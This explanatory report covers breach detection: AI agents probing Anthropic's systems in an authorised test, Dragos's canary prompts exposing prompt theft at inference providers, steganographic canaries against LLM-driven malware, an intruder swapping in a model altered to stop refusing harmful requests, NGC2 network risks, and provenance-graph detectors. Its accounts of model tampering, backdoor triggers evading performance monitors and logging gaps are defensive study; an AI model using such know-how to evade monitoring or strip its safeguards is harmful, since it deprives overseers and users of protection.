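Anthropic confirms that the agents accessed a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It says they never reached customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. A representative told reporters, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us". Anthropic added that it shut off the access the same day.

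That is a better result than any Drift customer is known to have achieved by monitoring alone, but it is hard to say how much better, because "the same day" could mean the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report. If it was the day of the first alert, Anthropic responded in less than 24 hours, which may still have been longer than the agents needed. If it was the day of the report, the alert could have gone unanswered for some time. Neither side has named the software or the flaws, so it is unclear whether the agents used valid credentials, as the Drift thieves did.

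The two companies also disagree about how Cathedral ran the test. It took place under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which authorises outsiders to look for weaknesses and report them. Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing and overstated what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Outsiders can't judge that claim without a count of the records Cathedral's agents opened.

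The complaint about disclosure also matters for detection. A defender rarely gets a full list of what an intruder did, but an authorised tester can supply one. The defender can then compare the list with its alerts to calculate recall, the share of the activity that its monitoring caught. If Cathedral left some tests out, Anthropic can't calculate recall accurately, and "some of Cathedral's activity" could mean most of it or very little.

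### How a planted marker works

Drift's customers had logs because the thieves accessed the customers' own databases. A company that sends its data to a supplier usually has no logs of what happens there, but it can plant a canary token in the data and wait for somebody to use the token.

Suppose the parcel company suspects its chat supplier. It opens an empty account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), turns on full logging and creates a working key. It puts the key in one invented customer message, records which message contains it, and sends that message to the supplier once. If someone tries to log in with the key, AWS records the time and the address the attempt came from, and the company looks up the key to find the message that carried it.

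This works because the key is unique. If the company had put the same key in messages to five suppliers, it would learn from an alarm that somebody had leaked the key, but not who. A unique key identifies the first recipient but does not prove that this supplier leaked it, since the supplier may have passed the message on to others.

### Two million marked prompts

HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, led a test of this method on companies that run AI models for others. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports that Dragos planted markers in two million prompts and found breaches at three providers.

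These providers sell inference, which means they run a model on a customer's prompt and return the answer. Many customers reach them through a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many providers. Every company along the route can read the whole prompt. Customers can ask for Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider should not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them.

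Between July and November 2026, the researchers sent their prompts to widely used AI services. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each secret appeared in only one prompt, which was sent once to one provider. The secrets included AWS keys for empty accounts, SSH passwords (for logging in to a remote machine), unique web links and references to private code repositories.

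The team also tried to map the routes that prompts took. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes two techniques they used. Each request contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. Some requests were also slightly malformed, which triggered error messages. Each router wrapped the next system's error message in its own, and the nested messages revealed the chain of systems. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system that it couldn't identify.

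### What Dragos found

The largest of the three breaches involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The thief took every request sent in those windows. The thief even had keys from requests that never reached a model because the provider had turned them away. Dragos infers that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived, not from storage or from the machines running the model. KBY Technologies notes that this has not been confirmed. If Dragos is right, a retention setting could not have protected those prompts, because the thief had them before the setting applied.

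In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the Zero Data Retention flag. One attacker appears to have been inside two of the three providers at once, since a single rented server used secrets from both at almost the same time. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the thief in the largest breach used the keys to list stored files, search for more secrets and try to create new users to keep access later. This produced tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The thief also tried to get access to AI models that Amazon hosts. That fits a wider pattern of hackers stealing AI access tokens to run models at other people's expense, which Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*.

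Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected the prompts they received. Someone using a Mac on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. The same machine then tested several AWS keys, one of which Dragos had sent through a different router. That router had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. Its operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

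A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos does not name, fetched the secret links from more than half of the marked prompts sent to its models between July and October, including links from about two-thirds of the requests that specified no data collection or no retention. Some of the prompts had gone to American companies that resell access to the laboratory's models.

### From planting to alarm

The time between planting a marker and hearing from it varied enormously.

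| Marker | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AWS keys sent to one provider in late October | Thief tested them | Within hours in some cases |
| Links in prompts to models from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company | Somebody or something opened them | 40 to 130 hours |
| Link in a single prompt | Somebody posted it in a workplace chat | 24 days |
| Link sent once to a large US provider's search service | The provider was still fetching it | More than two months |

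The figure of 40 to 130 hours comes from 송 (2026), *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, a Korean report on a warning OpenRouter emailed to its users.

These times combine the wait until somebody copies the marker and the wait until somebody uses it. The second wait can be very short. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a separate experiment with bait web servers, in which six rented machines stole 53 fake AWS credentials over six days and tried each one within ten seconds of taking it. Automated theft can therefore set off an alarm almost at once, while a person reading through stored prompts may take weeks to do so.

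In the 24-day case, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in a stored copy of the prompt. A plausible explanation is that staff were looking into Dragos's own complaint. That would be reasonable, but they would have had the full link only because someone had kept the prompt for more than three weeks.

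The providers had much longer detection delays. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Dragos published on 19 November, so the longest delay could have been up to about four months.

### The replies from providers

Dragos sells security products and has not named the three breached providers, so outside confirmation is important. Some confirmation came within days. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, collects public notices from three companies.

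| Company | Explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent put an access token in a public code repository, and an intruder used it to download stored prompt samples | Mainly 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | An intruder took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests as it processed them | 21 October to 8 November |
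| Novita | A routing error sent some requests on to MiniMax's own service | No dates given |

Together AI's notice is the strongest support for using planted markers. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. The company's own investigation found a theft where the markers had indicated one. The affected requests also go back to June, before Dragos began sending prompts, which supports Dragos's view that the thieves were taking real customers' data along with the decoys.

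Novita's case was different because it involved a mistake and no intruder. A marker can show that a secret went somewhere it should not have gone, but it can't be used to distinguish a mistake from an intrusion, so somebody then has to find out why it happened.

MiniMax's explanation would make some of the alarms less serious. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news digest in Chinese, reports that the company says its security monitoring copied links from some forwarded requests into a log and automatically opened some of those links. Some of the requests were marked for zero retention. MiniMax has switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders apart from the opened links.

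This explanation is plausible because security tools do open links to check for threats. It also fits the delay of 40 to 130 hours, if the links sat in a log first. But it would mean that the links were retained. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models through its platform as leaked.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each a provider's service for a particular model. It stressed that the findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter withdrew the status from some endpoints as a precaution, so the 125 are not all proven violations. It is not known whether the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached.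 OpenRouter plans to run similar tests continually.

Dragos's results don't give a rate of breaches either. Calculating one would require knowing how many providers were tested and how many marked prompts each received. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala belongs to a small group of providers that use special hardware to keep prompts private, and that together they handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. Three cases, one of them probably from this group, are too few to generalise from.

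### Markers hidden in documents

A fake key exposes a thief only if the thief tries to use it. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) at New York University designed a marker for thieves who just want to know what a document contains. They observed that attackers increasingly have a language model read stolen files for them, so they hide an identifier in the document's text. A filter at the AI service checks each upload for such identifiers before the model reads it, and blocks or reports the upload if it finds one.

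The first version marks existing documents by swapping ordinary spaces for lookalike characters, inserting zero-width characters, or replacing letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets. Readers don't notice the changes, but software that tidies up text can remove some of them.

The second version generates a decoy document with GPT-2, a small language model. At each step the model produces several plausible next words, and the hidden identifier determines which one goes into the text. A filter running the same model can retrace the choices and recover the identifier. Because the identifier is encoded in the wording, it can survive the removal of unusual characters. The researchers then add compatible marks of the first kind.

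Both versions kept the identifier in every test of ordinary handling and routine clean-up. After changes meant to destroy the marks, the filter still recovered 97% of identifiers from the second version. But one poor combination of marks cut that figure to 0% because the layers interfered with each other. A likely reason is that a swapped letter changes what GPT-2 reads, so the filter can no longer track the sequence of choices.

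The tests produced no false alarms, because each identifier includes a cryptographic check that ordinary text will not pass by chance. In a simulated ransomware attack, the filter blocked the marked files while the malware was still surveying the victim's machine, before it had encrypted anything.

The design depends on AI services agreeing to run the filter. It also can't detect a thief who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, which Hugging Face's investigators did for legitimate reasons in July. Dragos's AWS keys don't have this weakness, because AWS raises the alarm whichever model the thief uses.

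### Why silence is weak evidence

A planted key reveals a breach only if the intruder copies the prompt that contains it, finds the key and tries it. Suppose the chances of these steps, given a breach, are 50%, 80% and 75%. The key then reveals the breach 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 30% of the time. Suppose also that 5% of suppliers have a breach, and that somebody uses a key without any breach once in 10,000 cases, perhaps because one of the customer's employees finds and tries it.

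P(breach | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%

P(breach | silence) = (0.05 × 0.70) ÷ (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.9999) ≈ 3.6%

An alarm raises the customer's estimate of the probability of a breach from 5% to near certainty, because false alarms are even rarer than breaches. If there is no alarm, the estimate falls only to 3.6%.

An investigator should give much more weight to someone trying a planted key or password than to a machine opening a planted link, because harmless scanners can open links too, as MiniMax says its own system did. If scanners open the links at 10% of suppliers without a breach, the chance that an alarm means a breach falls from 99% to about 14%.

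Planting more markers has limited benefit because they tend to fail together. If ten AWS keys were independent and none triggered an alert, the chance of a breach would fall to about 0.15%, but a thief who isn't interested in AWS keys will ignore all ten. In late October the thief took every request sent during a few short windows, so one marked prompt in any of those windows would have been enough to reveal the theft, while a thousand sent at other times might have missed it. A customer with a limited number of markers should spread them out over time and use several kinds.

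Some breaches can't set off this type of marker. Between 8 and 10 November 2026, an intruder at the provider Prime Intellect replaced a model with a copy altered to stop refusing harmful requests. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports no evidence that prompts left its systems, so a planted key would probably have stayed unused throughout the 53-hour breach. Ordinary capability tests would also have missed the swap, because the altered model scored the same as the original. But on a standard set of 100 harmful prompts, the original refused 98 and the altered model refused 1. A customer who regularly sent a handful of those prompts and checked for refusals would almost certainly have noticed the change.

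## The US Army's command network prototype and the fear of an unseen intruder

Drift's customers could search their logs after the theft, but in September 2025 a US Army official warned that a prototype battlefield network kept no log of what its users did. The official rated the prototype "very high risk" because an adversary might get in and stay without anyone noticing. Nobody has reported a breach, so this case is about whether the Army could have detected one.

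### What the prototype connects

The network is called Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes four layers. The transport layer moves data by radio and satellite. The infrastructure layer provides computing and storage, in the cloud and on equipment that can work without it. The data layer gives all the applications a common source of information and includes AI services to analyse it. Soldiers use the application layer, for example to follow friendly forces on a map or plan a mission.

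*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes how a request for artillery fire travels through the system. A forward observer, a soldier who finds targets, carries a handheld device that connects to the division's main system over a mesh network, in which devices relay each other's messages. Algorithms in that system select which of its data to publish on the artillery's shared map, and an officer uses that information to send a mission to the guns. Some vehicles serve as "hubs" with their own computers, so other vehicles can still use applications when the link to the division fails.

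Much of the data comes from sensors. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) describes sensors that report fuel and ammunition levels in some vehicles and others that track soldiers' vital signs. AI tools help recognise targets, predict supply needs and plan missions.

The software comes from many companies. Defense One reported more than a dozen vendors in February 2026. By August there were over 60, with more than 40 applications built around Lattice, a platform from the defence company Anduril, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build applications, according to Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026). The vendor counts may not be directly comparable, but each new application is another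 possible point of entry, as is each tablet that a soldier might lose to the enemy.

### The memo of September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on 5 September 2025. Anduril had won the $100 million prototype contract only months earlier. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reports three main complaints:

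- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's security clearance or need.
- The system did not log what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access". Persistent access survives ordinary disruptions such as a restart or a changed password. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes another passage in which Chiulli blamed an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

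The missing log was the worst of these problems for detection. If the system had logged users' actions, the Army could at least have found out later that somebody had opened files without needing them. Without a log, even a user who copied every file would be hard to detect. A log added in October would not show what happened in September, so the Army may never be able to rule out an early intrusion.

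The vulnerability counts are weaker evidence. A flaw that "needs assessment" may turn out to be harmless, or an attacker may have no way to reach it. Finding more than 200 such flaws in each of three applications therefore doesn't mean that an attacker has 600 ways in.

GAO reports that the Army considered the Anduril prototype to have low technical risk, partly because it continued earlier work on a larger scale. This doesn't contradict the memo, because the rating was about whether the company could build the system, not how secure it was.

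### The replies and the reported fixes

Anduril replied that it had already addressed the concerns as part of normal development and that the memo was "an outdated snapshot". Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies part of the data layer, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Neither reply contradicts the memo, because Anduril was describing a later version of the system and Palantir was speaking only for its own product.

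Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and reducing them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). On 3 October, four weeks after the memo, Garciga told Reuters that developers had fixed many of the issues within days or weeks and that probably only one application still had vulnerabilities. The headline of Collins's *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), published the day before, was therefore slightly premature.

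These are quick repairs for a new system, but nobody who replied explained what changed in the logging. Patching a known flaw is also easier than showing that nobody exploited it before the fix.

More evidence of monitoring had emerged by the summer of 2026. Joe Welch, the official in charge of the programme, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. Army Cyber Command had also assessed the network's defences alongside the past year's tests. In recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it.

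Chiulli thought the prototype lacked this kind of detection. But this is only one case, and Axios doesn't report what the investigators found or how long the application had been misbehaving. The false-alarm rate matters because quarantining an application in battle takes it away from the soldiers who need it. If each of 40 applications were wrongly quarantined once in 100 days, the division would lose one every two and a half days on average. An enemy who learned what triggers a quarantine might also cause one on purpose.

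### Jamming that looked like a fault

The Army tested the prototype mainly with the 4th Infantry Division. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the division met 11 of 13 critical objectives at an exercise in late 2025. In early 2026, a squadron lost contact with the division's cloud during a simulated jamming attack. It kept working with local data and exchanged updates when the link returned.

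The Army's evaluators were positive about that winter's tests but noted that the transport layer was "not stressed to the fullest capacity", according to GAO. They left a review of system vulnerabilities for later events, along with tests of how the data layer works with the cloud over poor links. Part of the security evaluation still had to be done five months after the memo.

The hardest test of the links came in May, in an exercise called Ivy Mass. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) reports that the attacking side had a dozen high-powered jammers and 11 cyber red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses. The attackers did best when they only partly jammed the soldiers' communications. Soldiers who knew they were being jammed switched on equipment that senses enemy signals. When the network was merely slow, they assumed it was faulty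 and spent their time troubleshooting.

The soldiers faced the same problem as an operator who has to tell an intrusion from a fault, although jamming alone doesn't give anyone access to a system and so isn't a breach as defined here. Their guess was reasonable, since weather, satellite trouble and user error cause most slow connections. An attacker can take advantage of that by keeping the damage within the normal range.

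Developers are working on algorithms for NGC2 that would tell users whether a poor connection is due to jamming. The Army can test them with a small device that engineers put in line with a vehicle's communications equipment to imitate jamming without transmitting anything (Feeney, 2026, *Emulating the invisible threat*). The engineers know when they degraded each link, so they could compare those times with the soldiers' reports and calculate recall and a false-alarm rate.

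Feeney gives neither figure, but reports of overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds at Ivy Mass. Soldiers may have become better at recognising interference, but there was also far more of it. Neither Feeney nor Breaking Defense says how many cyber intrusions soldiers noticed, which would be the most direct evidence on Chiulli's concern.

About 10,000 soldiers took part in the final test of the prototype, in the Mojave Desert in July. Officials called it a success, but soldiers told DefenseScoop that hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not show all the data they needed (*'Ready, but not done'*, 2026). Each of these faults could hide an attack, because soldiers who are used to missing data have little reason to report it.

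The Army is expanding the system anyway. In October it gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with I Corps, which operates in the Pacific. Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, quotes the company's warning that units there may be thousands of miles apart and have to work with "disrupted and intermittent communications". The commander responsible for fielding the system says the timetable depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

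### Sending security records over a weak link

Computers in an office network usually send their logs to a central monitor as they write them, but a vehicle in the field may be out of contact for hours. When its link works, the logs share it with orders, positions and requests for fire, and few commanders would delay those to send logs. Transmitting is also dangerous. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, notes that in Ukraine even very small signals have led to attacks on units within minutes.

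Suppose a node, such as a hub vehicle, produces 2 megabits of logs a second. Its link works 30% of the time and, when it does, has 0.256 megabits a second to spare for logs. These figures are invented, not measured on NGC2.

Average capacity for logs = 0.256 × 0.30 = 0.0768 megabits a second

Share of logs sent = 0.0768 ÷ 2 = 3.84%

The node writes 21.6 gigabytes of logs a day and sends about 0.8, so one day's logs would take 26 days to send. Even if compression shrank the logs to a tenth of their size, the link could carry only 38% of them.

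Sending a random 3.84% of the records would be a poor choice because correlation usually needs particular pairs, such as a strange login and the file transfer that followed it. If an intrusion left 20 records on the node, there would be a 54% chance that at least one reached the monitor, but the chance that both records in a particular pair arrived would be 0.0384², or about 1 in 680.

Defenders have three better options.

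| Response | What crosses the link | What defenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Detect on the node | Short alerts | Attacks that show up only when someone compares several nodes |
| Send summaries | Counts and lists of unusual events | Details, and any event the summary leaves out |
| Store records for later | Nothing until the link improves | Time, and the whole record if the node is destroyed |

Detecting on the node is fastest. A one-kilobyte alert takes about 0.03 seconds to send once the link is up, and the node can quarantine a program without waiting for anybody. But the detector has to share the vehicle's computers with the applications, and it may miss recent attacks if the weak link has also delayed its updates. An intruder who gains full control of the node can switch it off.

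Summaries let a central team compare nodes. If 30 vehicles each report one login from the same unknown device, the pattern is obvious even though each login looked harmless. But somebody has to decide in advance what the summaries include, and a summary that counts logins without naming the devices would hide this pattern.

Stored records are the best evidence for determining the extent of a breach. Ten days of logs fill only 216 gigabytes, and a 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer them in under five hours once the node is back at base. But if the node sends them only then, the detection delay could still be as long as the mission. The node also needs to protect the records from tampering, for example by regularly sending a hash of the latest logs to another machine.

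The options work best together. The node can send alerts at once, send summaries when there is room, and keep everything else until the central team asks for it. Even then, the team has to ask for very little, because ten minutes of full logs would take 78 minutes to send over a working link, or more than four hours at the average rate.

A hub could also correlate the signals from the vehicles connected to it, which would catch some attacks that a single vehicle would miss. NGC2's design suits this because the hubs already have computers that can work without the division's cloud.

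Silence from a node is hard to interpret under any of these arrangements, because the node may be out of range or jammed, or an intruder may have turned its logging off. Numbering the records helps. If record 5,000 arrives right after record 4,200, 799 records are missing and the monitor can ask for them later. If records stop arriving while the vehicle is still sending its position, the link is probably working and the logging is worth checking.

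### Zero trust, step by step

Older networks often trusted anyone who had got inside. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) notes that zero trust checks those already inside the network as well as outsiders, so it is a fairly direct answer to the memo's first two complaints.

A zero trust system checks every user, device and request. If a supply clerk uses a tablet to request the division's target list, the system verifies the clerk's identity and confirms that the Army issued the tablet and that its software is up to date. It then checks whether supply clerks may read target lists and, because they may not, refuses the request. According to the memo, the clerk could have opened the list in the September 2025 prototype.

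The system also divides the network into segments. The fuel-tracking application can reach the fuel data but has no route to the artillery software, so an intruder who takes over the fuel application has to get through another check before reaching that software.

Finally, the system logs each decision, with the user, the device, the request and the answer.

The checks and the segments mainly prevent harm, while most of the gain in detection comes from the log. A refused request can be an early warning, because an intruder exploring an unfamiliar network is likely to ask for things the stolen account isn't allowed to open. Permitted requests matter more afterwards, when investigators need to list everything the account opened. Segments help detection indirectly, because they force an intruder to make more requests, each of which is logged.

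Refusals also have innocent causes. For example, a clerk who changes jobs but keeps the old permissions will cause many of them. As with Drift, an intruder who uses a stolen account only for its normal work will not cause any refusals.

Zero trust does little about the complaint in the memo that the Army could not verify the software, because a flawed application with the right permissions passes every check. The code scans Welch described address that problem, and the segments limit the damage if the scans miss a flaw.

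Weak links cause two further difficulties, the first of which is the volume of data. A hub that makes 100 decisions a second and writes 500 bytes for each would produce 0.4 megabits a second, about five times the average capacity of the link in the example. If 1% of the decisions were refusals, the hub could send the records of all the refusals using about 5% of the capacity and store the other records.

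The other difficulty is that permissions go out of date. Suppose an enemy captures a tablet at 10:00 and the division cancels its credential at 10:10, but the local hub is out of contact until 13:00. The hub will accept the tablet until then. It could instead refuse everyone while the link is down, but then an enemy could shut down the unit's applications by jamming the link. Credentials that expire after a few hours limit the risk, but they also lock out honest soldiers in a long outage.

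Frequent checks also slow soldiers down. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told Axios that troops wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles repeatedly had to enter long passwords on early tablets. The vendors changed the design so that soldiers log in once and other security controls run in the background. This seems a sensible compromise, but the background controls must then detect when a logged-in tablet changes hands.

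### Sensors, open data and run-time monitors

In 2023 the National Academies called for a zero-trust architecture in the Air Force's AI systems, as one part of a layered defence. Its committee reasoned that testers can't try every possible cyber breach of a model, and that the most likely threats come through ordinary access to the data, model or software. It judged that conventional weaknesses, such as software flaws and insiders, often matter more than attacks designed for AI.

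The committee also described attacks that don't need access to the network. An enemy can camouflage a vehicle so that an AI system misclassifies it. The camera is genuine, its credential is valid and nobody has altered the image, so every zero-trust check succeeds. An adversary can also manipulate public images that developers later use to train a model. Access controls on the Army's own network can't prevent this, because the manipulation happens before the images reach it.

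Some security companies want to extend zero trust to the data itself. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*, Finch argues that a system should treat all incoming content as untrusted until the content has been checked. Finch works for Everfox, which sells products that do this. Such checks are useful against a file that carries malware, but much less useful against an accurate photograph of a well-made decoy.

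Run-time monitors of an AI component's performance can catch some attacks that get past these defences. The National Academies want testers to try out such monitors with simulated backdoor attacks. The monitors also suit a weak network connection, because they can run on the node and send only an alert.

A monitor of overall performance can miss a narrow attack. Suppose a target recogniser correctly identifies 950 of 1,000 vehicles, and a hidden trigger makes it miss five more. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 94.5%, a drop that a change in the weather could also cause. In battle, the monitor would have no correct answers to check against, so it would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a disagreement between the camera and another sensor.

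A monitor can also detect poor performance without identifying the cause. The National Academies note that dirt on a sensor, or even an update to its software, can gradually degrade an AI system. Tests of a monitor should therefore include dust, heat and failing links as well as simulated attacks. Otherwise the testers won't learn how often it mistakes a problem like a dirty camera for a backdoor.

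## Tracing an intrusion across many machines: the DARPA datasets and their detectors

A monitor on one vehicle or server can detect odd activity there, but an intruder usually crosses several machines. The most developed way to follow an intruder is to build a provenance graph from operating-system records. Its nodes are processes (running programs), files and network connections, and its edges are events, such as a process reading a file. Researchers mostly test this method on attacks that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) staged. Early papers reported near-perfect results, but work published since 2025 has shown that many of the measurements were misleading.

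### A graph built by hand

One night the parcel company's training server downloads a road dataset that contains malicious code. The operating systems of two machines record these events:

| Machine | Process | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training server | Downloader | receives from | Outside website |
| Training server | Downloader | writes | roads.zip |
| Training server | Loader | reads | roads.zip |
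| Training server | Loader | starts | Shell |
| Training server | Shell | reads | Credential file |
| Training server | Shell | sends to | Database server |
| Database server | Login service | receives from | Training server |
| Database server | Login service | starts | Export program |

Each event looks ordinary. The downloader fetches datasets every night, and the loader often starts a shell to unpack them. Backup scripts read the credential file, and the training server regularly queries the database for recent orders. A detector that examined one event at a time would be unlikely to flag any of them.

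The graph joins the events by drawing arrows in the direction of influence:

website → downloader → roads.zip → loader → shell → login service → export program

Another arrow runs from the credential file to the shell. Together, the arrows show that a file from a stranger led to a process that read the company's password and then logged in to another machine. No normal job at the company should produce that path.

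The tool links the two machines' records by matching the addresses and port numbers that both recorded for the same connection. The match also gives the order of events if the clocks disagree.

An investigator can trace backwards from the export program to find the cause, or forwards from roads.zip to find what else it reached. Backward tracing works poorly for long-running processes. If the loader had read 50,000 files before it started the shell, all 50,000 would be possible causes, a problem researchers call dependence explosion.

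### The staged attacks

DARPA's Transparent Computing programme ran several exercises on imitation company networks. According to *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023), a red team attacked web, email and remote-login servers while browsing websites and checking email to create harmless background activity. Another team recorded everything with several capture systems, which gave the datasets their names. E3-THEIA, for example, is what the THEIA system recorded in the third exercise.

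In one E3-THEIA attack, the intruder exploited a flaw in Firefox to save and run a malicious program called "clean". That program fetched a second one, which fetched a third. A few days later, the intruder injected code into the mail program and used it to probe every known machine on the network.

A related dataset, OpTC, covers many more machines. According to *Stepping out of Flatland* (2023), it contains over 17 billion events from about 500 computers, which ran scripts that imitated office work. The data covers a week of harmless activity, then three days that include attacks, which averages about 3.4 million events per computer per day. *Malicious Cyber Activity Detection Using Zigzag Persistence* (2023) lists malicious PowerShell programs, credential theft, network scanning and movement from one machine to another among the attacks.

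Cheng and colleagues counted the hostile events in the graphs they built:

| Dataset | Events in the graph | Hostile events | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3-THEIA | 32.4 million | 3,119 | 0.010% |
| E3-CADETS | 10.1 million | 1,248 | 0.012% |
| E5-THEIA | 55.4 million | 86,111 | 0.156% |
| E5-CADETS | 26.5 million | 793 | 0.003% |
| OpTC | 75.0 million | 33,504 | 0.045% |

These shares are tiny, but all are higher than the 0.001% in the parcel company's base-rate example. The OpTC graph holds less than 1% of the dataset's 17 billion events, so the share of hostile events in the full dataset could be far lower.

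### How Kairos finds a path

Kairos is an anomaly detector trained on harmless activity. It reads events in time order and recognises nine relations, including read, write, start and send.

It first turns each file path or network address into a list of numbers. For /home/admin/clean, it encodes /home, /home/admin and the full path, then adds the results, so files in the same folder get similar numbers. Each node also has a "state", another list of numbers that summarises its history and changes after every event.

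When an event links two nodes, a neural network examines their states and a sample of their neighbours. It then estimates the probability of each of the nine relations. Kairos compares this prediction with what happened:

surprise = −ln(probability given to the relation that occurred)

If the network gave "read" a probability of 90% and the process did read the file, the surprise is 0.11. If it gave "start" a probability of 1% and the loader started a shell, the surprise is 4.6.

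Kairos then divides time into 15-minute windows and looks for suspicious nodes in each. A suspicious node must take part in an event whose surprise is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average. It must also be rare in harmless activity:

rareness = ln(N ÷ (n + 1))

Here N is the number of windows and n is the number that contain the node. With 1,000 windows, a program that appears in 499 of them scores 0.7, and one that has never appeared scores 6.9. The rareness test matters because the network predicts only the type of relation, so it can assign a high probability to "send" even when the destination is new.

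Kairos puts two windows in the same queue if they share a suspicious node, even if they are days apart. This avoids the weakness of the parcel company's 15-minute correlation rule. Each window's score is the average of its high surprise values, and Kairos multiplies the scores to rate the queue. Linked windows scoring 3, 2 and 4 give 24, whereas a single window scoring 4 gives only 4. If the highest-scoring harmless queue reached 10, Kairos would raise an alert for the linked windows only. However, ten linked windows scoring just 1.3 each would give almost 14, so a harmless but unusual program that runs every day could eventually set off an alarm.

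Finally, Kairos merges repeated events and keeps clusters of surprising events. For E3-THEIA, it reduced 3.4 million events in the flagged windows to a graph with 20 nodes and 31 edges. For OpTC, it reduced about 1.1 million events to 101 edges.

Kairos flagged every window that contained an attack in all the DARPA datasets. In OpTC it flagged 22 hostile windows and 16 harmless ones, so 58% of its alerts were correct. Cheng and colleagues then reclassified ten of the 16 as hostile because they involved processes that the attacker had compromised earlier, which raised the figure to 84%. The change is defensible because an investigator would want to know about those processes, but Cheng and colleagues made it after seeing the results.

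### Labelling the neighbours as hostile

A 15-minute window can contain thousands of nodes. If a test counts the whole window as hostile, a detector gets full credit for flagging it, even though almost everything inside is harmless. *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025) identified three versions of this problem in earlier work. ThreaTrace, Flash and Magic counted every node within two steps of an attack node as hostile. Kairos and EdgeTorrent counted every node in the same batch of events as an attack node, and R-CAID counted everything descended from the attack's starting point.

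The team went through DARPA's documents and logs by hand to identify the nodes involved in each attack. The table compares their counts with those from the older methods.

| Dataset | All nodes in test | Within two steps | Same batch | Descendants | Attack nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3-CADETS | 268,153 | 12,852 | 4,929 | 2,062 | 68 |
| E3-THEIA | 699,295 | 25,362 | 51,098 | 35,794 | 118 |
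| E5-CADETS | 3,111,378 | 20,524 | 717,783 | 401,065 | 123 |
| E5-THEIA | 747,452 | 162,724 | 61,368 | 9,374 | 69 |

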